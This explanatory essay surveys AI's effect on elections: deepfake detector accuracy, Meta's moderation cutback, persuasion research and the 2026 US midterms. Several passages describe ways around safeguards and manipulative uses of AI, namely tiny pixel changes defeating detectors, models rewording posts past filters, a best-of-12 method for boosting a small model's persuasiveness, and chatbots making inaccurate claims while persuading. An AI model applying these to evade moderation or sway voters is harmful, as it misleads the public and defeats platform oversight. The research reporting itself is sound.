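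*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that the AUC of leading open-source detectors fell by 50 per cent for video, 48 per cent for audio and 45 per cent for images compared with earlier benchmarks. A detector whose nearly perfect AUC falls by half is no better than chance. Commercial detectors did better, but none reached 90 per cent accuracy or matched human forensic analysts.

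Even 90 per cent accuracy would cause problems on a large platform. If 100 of 10,000 political videos were deepfakes, a detector that was right about 90 per cent of both the fake and the genuine videos would catch 90 deepfakes but also flag 990 genuine videos. Only one flag in 12 would be correct, so a platform that removed every flagged video would mostly remove real political speech.

Political material is particularly hard for detectors to judge. *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) cites crowded scenes, faces turned away from the camera and the heavy compression that social networks apply to images. New events and visual styles also keep appearing, so a detector's training data soon goes out of date.

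Newer tests have found the same weakness. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) lists one detector that scores around 99 per cent on controlled datasets but only about 80 per cent on deepfakes from the internet. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites research suggesting that much of the apparent progress comes from detectors learning quirks of a test set rather than signs of forgery.

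*CivicBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI-generated political video, found that every detector lost accuracy on material unlike its training data. It also tested detectors designed to withstand tampering on a set that included clips from recent generators such as Sora 2 and Veo 3.1. After tiny changes to pixel brightness, two of these detectors caught only 30 and 35 per cent of the fakes.

Deepfake detectors can help a human analyst decide what to examine, but in 2024 they were not reliable enough to find election disinformation on their own. Most of that year's viral falsehoods did not involve AI, so even a perfect deepfake detector would have missed them.

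### Meta's retreat from automated enforcement

Clegg wrote in December 2024 that Meta's moderation error rates were "too high" and that it removed harmless content too often. In January 2025, the company announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the US and move to Community Notes, in which users add context to posts. Meta's *Our approach to misinformation* explains that a note appears only if users agree that it is helpful. Outside the US, Meta still works with more than 90 fact-checking organisations.

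Meta also cut back its automated enforcement. It would keep looking for the most serious and illegal content but wait for users to report less harmful violations, according to the digital rights group SMEX. Platformer's *How Meta’s take on Community Notes misses the mark* describes this as an end to scanning most new posts, and attributes the decision partly to frustration with high error rates and partly to fear of retribution from Trump.

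The errors come partly from a trade-off. A moderation system typically gives each post a score and removes those above a threshold. Raising the threshold leaves up more harmless posts, but also more violating ones. Rosen said in 2021 that Facebook already set a high threshold for automatic removal. Meta's complaint about wrongful removals three years later suggests that its systems still could not reliably distinguish harmless posts from violating ones.

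Meta later published its precision, the share of removals that were correct. Social Media Today reported that this was more than 90 per cent on Facebook and more than 87 per cent on Instagram, so up to one removal in ten on Facebook and about one in eight on Instagram could have been a mistake even after the cutback. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a much lower error rate, less than 0.1 per cent in a quarter, because it is a share of everything people posted on the two platforms rather than of removals. People posted hundreds of billions of items, so that rate would allow for hundreds of millions of wrongful removals.

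Social Media Today reported that proactive detection by Meta's systems also fell after the change, by 7 per cent for hateful conduct and 12 per cent for bullying and harassment. Meta said this was partly because it had scaled back detection in areas with many false positives while it improved its models.

After Meta relaxed its automated enforcement, it reported that the prevalence of harmful posts was about the same in most problem areas at the end of 2025. Prevalence should have risen if AI had been keeping out large numbers of these posts, so much of the scanning might have made little difference to what people saw. However, Meta had also changed its rules, and SMEX argued that similarly stable figures from early 2025 probably didn't reflect what was happening on the platforms. The US change had a clearer effect on false news, because it removed the fact-checkers' ratings that the matching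 software had used to find and label copies.

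## Why AI did not disrupt the 2024 elections, and what has happened since

AI fakes made up a small share of the falsehoods of 2024, and platforms used AI to contain some of the rest. That doesn't show that AI defences kept the impact low, as LeCun's second and third claims require. The impact might have been low anyway, because false content rarely reaches many people, people who want falsehoods already have plenty, and voters seldom change their minds. These explanations have better evidence than the one based on AI defences, though it comes mostly from research on ordinary campaigning.

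### Reach, demand and persuasion

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay make the fullest case for these explanations in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic (Yet)*. They argue that a large volume of AI misinformation can affect an election only if it reaches people and persuades them. Reaching people is the "main bottleneck", because attention is limited and a fake competes with entertainment and every other campaign message. Most people also get their political news from a few sources they trust, and those sources would badly damage their reputations by publishing fakes.

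The fake Biden call in New Hampshire was cheap to make, but Tech Policy Press' *Five Myths About How AI Will Affect 2024 Elections* (2024) points out that the sender also needed local voters' phone numbers.

Demand for false content matters too. Simon and Altay cite research showing that a narrow fringe sees most of the false and inflammatory content online and tends to seek it out. Someone who already has more stories about stolen elections than they can read gains little from more of them. A mislabelled photograph can also satisfy them if it supports the story they want, which fits the finding that cheap fakes far outnumbered AI fakes in 2024. The argument is weaker for falsehoods people didn't seek out, such as those in a phone call or in the Bangladeshi videos where candidates seemed to withdraw.

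Even content that reaches voters may not change their votes. Simon and Altay cite a meta-analysis by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections. The average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero, both in those experiments and in nine more that Kalla and Broockman ran themselves.

Another trial covered about 2 million voters whom the researchers considered persuadable. About 1.7 million of them received an average of 754 political ads each over eight months. The ads had small effects on who voted, much smaller than commentators often assume. In a third experiment, researchers removed political ads from Facebook and Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 US election and found no effect on turnout, political knowledge or how people felt about the candidates.

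These experiments tested normal campaigning, and a shocking fake might have more effect than a typical ad. A fake that gives the wrong polling date could also work without changing anyone's political views. Still, if professional campaigns can barely change how people vote with hundreds of ads per person, a fake account with few real followers is unlikely to do much better.

### The case for AI defences

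LeCun's supporters can fairly reply that distribution is hard partly because of automated systems. If platforms left fake accounts alone, someone could very cheaply use 10,000 of them to push a story into people's feeds. Because platforms remove many of them, that person has to build a real audience or pay for one. Clegg likewise said that AI had not helped operators get past Meta's "trip wires".

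The protection probably varies between platforms. Interconnects' *Disinformation with LLMs* predicted that large companies such as Meta would cope because they have better ways to authenticate users. It predicted that smaller platforms that rely on filtering text would struggle, because a language model can reword a post until it gets through the filter.

The reply works best for covert networks. It doesn't explain why the advertising trials found such small effects, since those ads had paid distribution and no moderation system blocked them. It also doesn't cover falsehoods from politicians with large followings.

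A platform could test how much its automated enforcement matters by switching off part of it in randomly chosen regions, then measuring how many election falsehoods people there saw and believed. A large rise in both would be strong evidence for LeCun's claim. If people saw many more falsehoods but believed no more of them, enforcement would be limiting exposure but having little effect on opinion. If exposure hardly changed, weak demand and the general difficulty of finding an audience would be enough to explain the lack of disruption in 2024.

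Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. It would be ethically awkward because the platform would knowingly expose people to harmful content. But the trial that removed political ads shows that large experiments on Facebook and Instagram are possible. Comparing Meta's apps with X or Telegram is a poor substitute, since operators choose where to post and the platforms have different users. Meta's cutback in 2025 might have allowed a before-and-after comparison, but the company changed its rules at the same time.

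The evidence is mixed for the third claim, that defenders keep the advantage because they have more people and resources. Greater resources are not much help if defenders stop sharing what they know. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites officials and others who said that cooperation between the US government, the states and industry had weakened before the November 2026 midterm elections. Meanwhile, AI was giving foreign operatives cheaper ways to produce and spread deceptive messages.

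*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that OpenAI stopped that October. The operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their articles, and were trying to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. OpenAI stopped them, but some outlets had published the work, which gave the operatives an audience without the need for fake social media accounts. OpenAI could see how the operatives were using ChatGPT, while the developer of an open-weight model could not have seen how they were using it.

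### Chatbots that persuade

Most of the evidence that persuasion is hard comes from ads and other one-way messages, whereas a chatbot can answer a voter's objections. In an early study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive AI messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But two larger studies, published in *Science* and *Nature* in December 2025, found substantial effects.

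*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, describes an experiment with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that was trying to change their mind, and rated it again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, the conversations moved opinions by 9.4 points in the average condition. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

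A conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message the same model wrote. Between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point, while telling the model to focus on facts and evidence worked much better.

In the most persuasive conditions, 29.7 per cent of the models' claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. The errors were more likely a side effect of packing so many claims into a conversation than the reason people were persuaded, because a model that the researchers told to make things up was no more convincing. A campaign could therefore spread a lot of misinformation through a chatbot without intending to deceive anyone.

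Hackenburg and colleagues had a small version of Meta's open-weight Llama draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and used a second model to pick the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o. Attackers with little money could use the same method.

In the *Nature* study *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots talk with more than 2,300 Americans in late summer 2024, arguing for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations took about six minutes, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. They shifted support by about 2.9 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of that shift remained some 41 days later. In similar experiments around the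 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the shift was about 10 points. When the researchers stopped the chatbots from using facts and evidence, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by about 78 per cent in Poland.

Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, compare these results with political advertising, which they say realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The advertising figure measures changes in vote choice, while the chatbot results measure changes in support for a candidate. A Trump supporter whose support for Harris rises from 20 to 23 out of 100 will still vote for Trump.

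The study setting also helped the chatbots. Participants had agreed to take part, and Nature Asia (2025) notes that they knew the AI would try to persuade them. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested campaign ads on an equally captive audience, randomly assigning 5,267 people to a chatbot, a 30-to-60-second campaign video or a placebo. They found no evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive than the video. Some of the chatbots' apparent advantage over advertising may therefore come from comparing people who have to pay attention with people who can ignore the ads.

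Outside a study, a campaign has to get voters to start a political conversation with a chatbot and stay in it, which Hackenburg and colleagues call a "critical bottleneck". Distribution may therefore limit persuasive chatbots much as it limited deepfakes.

But Narayanan's argument that AI makes persuasion no easier, which LeCun shared in 2023, has become harder to defend. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, yet AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. Its replies averaged 294 words, while theirs averaged 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

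These effects also extend beyond questionnaire answers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on behaviour in experiments where 14,779 British adults could sign a real petition with their name and email address.

### Chatbots that correct false beliefs

The same ability could help protect voters, as LeCun's fourth claim predicts. Simon and Altay describe a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with a language model greatly reduced belief in false conspiracy theories but not in true ones, such as MK Ultra, a covert CIA programme. This is encouraging, because a tool that made people doubt everything would not protect them.

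However, correction depends on trust. In the experiment behind *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT had three replies to talk people out of economic misconceptions, and it was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased. A politician who wanted supporters to keep believing a falsehood could tell them that chatbots were biased against their side.

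Popular chatbots did fairly well on election falsehoods when the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, tested them between February and August 2026. Ahmed, who worked on the study, reports that they consistently pushed back against claims such as rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud. But most of them could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own, so they could still pass on a new deepfake.

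*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton University, which found that most AI answers about when, where and how to vote were accurate 92 to 95 per cent of the time. Accuracy was lower in Spanish. At 92 per cent, about one answer in 12 is wrong, which is a lot for a question like where to vote.

In all these tests, the user starts a conversation or asks a question, so none of them tests the spam filter that LeCun predicted. Few voters were using chatbots even for advice. A Pew Research Center survey that Bode and Groome cite found that only 8 per cent of US adults had used one for information about the 2026 election. But about two in five voters had received election details through an AI search summary, according to a political consultants' survey reported in Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm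 elections?* (2026).

Political groups are already trying to influence the answers these systems give voters. According to Xinhua, the left-wing group Run for Something has a platform called CampSight that tracks language models' answers about candidates and recommends ways to change them. On the right, the Center for Campaign Innovation studies which sources the models cite. "We're campaigning for the AI vote now," its executive director, Eric Wilson, told The Atlantic. If such efforts work, an assistant could deliver the persuasion that LeCun expected it to block.

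### The 2026 midterms

Clegg warned in December 2024 that AI's low impact was very likely to change. Linzer and Harper (2025) likewise wrote in *Countdown to the Midterms* that the absence of a catastrophe in 2024 "should not be mistaken for stability". AI content in US campaigns then increased enormously.

The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found about $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 election cycle. By October 2026 it had identified 220 such ads, with more than $137 million spent on them, and said these figures were almost certainly too low because AI is hard to detect. The final figure was $187 million, and 90 per cent of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*).

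Some of these ads showed events that never happened, though not every AI-generated ad is deceptive. One depicted Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at a card that read "Celebrate 9/11". Many ads didn't disclose that they used AI. In *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Ridout and Franz (2026) attribute this to a patchwork of state laws.

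These ads are a useful test because their sponsors paid for an audience, which avoided the distribution problem. Systems that detect fake accounts wouldn't have stopped them either, since political groups were advertising through ordinary channels. If AI fakes had been harmless in 2024 only because few people saw them, paid AI ads should have had a clear effect in 2026.

AI-generated political ads don't seem to have had an effect on voters. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas, and that Republicans suffered heavy losses. These results fit the view that persuasion is hard whatever the technology. They are weaker evidence than a field experiment, though, because Talarico might have won by more without the deepfakes. Republican groups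 also bought nearly all the AI ads, so a bad year for the party would make the ads look useless even if they had won some votes.

Open Measures' *After the Vote*, which monitored online communities, found that the election results raised tensions but did not lead to disruptive activity. In *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, experts told Walker (2026) that they feared voters would start to doubt what was real. That harm would be slower and harder to see in election results. Clegg was right that the use of AI would grow, but there is still no good evidence that it has changed the result of a US election.

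LeCun doesn't appear to have returned to the subject since he left Meta. He is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs (LeCun and Manyika, *Learning Abstractions*, 2026), and in recent interviews he has mostly discussed other fears. He has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). He also told Axios in 2026 that AI tools were "still not very good at reasoning". If he is right, today's assistants are not yet the ones he expected to recognise propaganda.
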